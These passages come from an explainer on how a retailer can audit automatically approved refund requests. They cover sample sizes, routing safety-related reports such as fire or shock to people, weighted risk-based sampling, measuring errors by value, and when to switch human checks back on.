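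Auditing a large enough sample would take too long. The retailer would need 30,000 clean cases to show that the rate is below one in 10,000, which would take 750 days at 40 audits a day. A perfect 50-cent check is worth having unless the rate is below one in 200,000, and showing that the rate is that low would take 600,000 clean cases, or 41 years.

The retailer therefore has to decide which requests could be dangerous and keep them out of auto-pass, however accurate the software seems. Any letter that mentions smoke, shock or fire should go to a person, and so should any refund above a fixed amount. The retailer can test this filter by planting safety reports, including some that describe the danger in unusual words, such as "the plug went brown".

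Auditors can also check a larger share of the requests in risky groups. If 20 of the 800 auto-passed requests each day concern electrical goods, a random sample of 40 includes about one of them. The retailer could instead audit all 20 and choose the other 20 audits at random from the remaining 780 requests. To estimate the overall error rate, it would count each error found in the second group 39 times, because only one in 39 of those requests is audited. This estimate would be less precise than one from a random sample of 40 across all 800 requests.

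Measuring the value of errors as well as their number reveals some of this risk. In Deng's card-payment data, fraud's share of the automatically approved value was about three times its share of the number of approved payments. In data on cryptocurrency transactions, fraud's share by value was about 4 per cent of its share by number. A limit on the number of errors would therefore have been too lenient for the card payments and needlessly strict for the cryptocurrency transactions.

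The rule for restoring checks should differ too. Four errors in 300 is a sensible threshold for restoring checks on $40 refunds, but a single missed report of a fire should stop auto-pass for that type of product the same day, and auto-pass should stay off until someone finds out why the filter let the report through.
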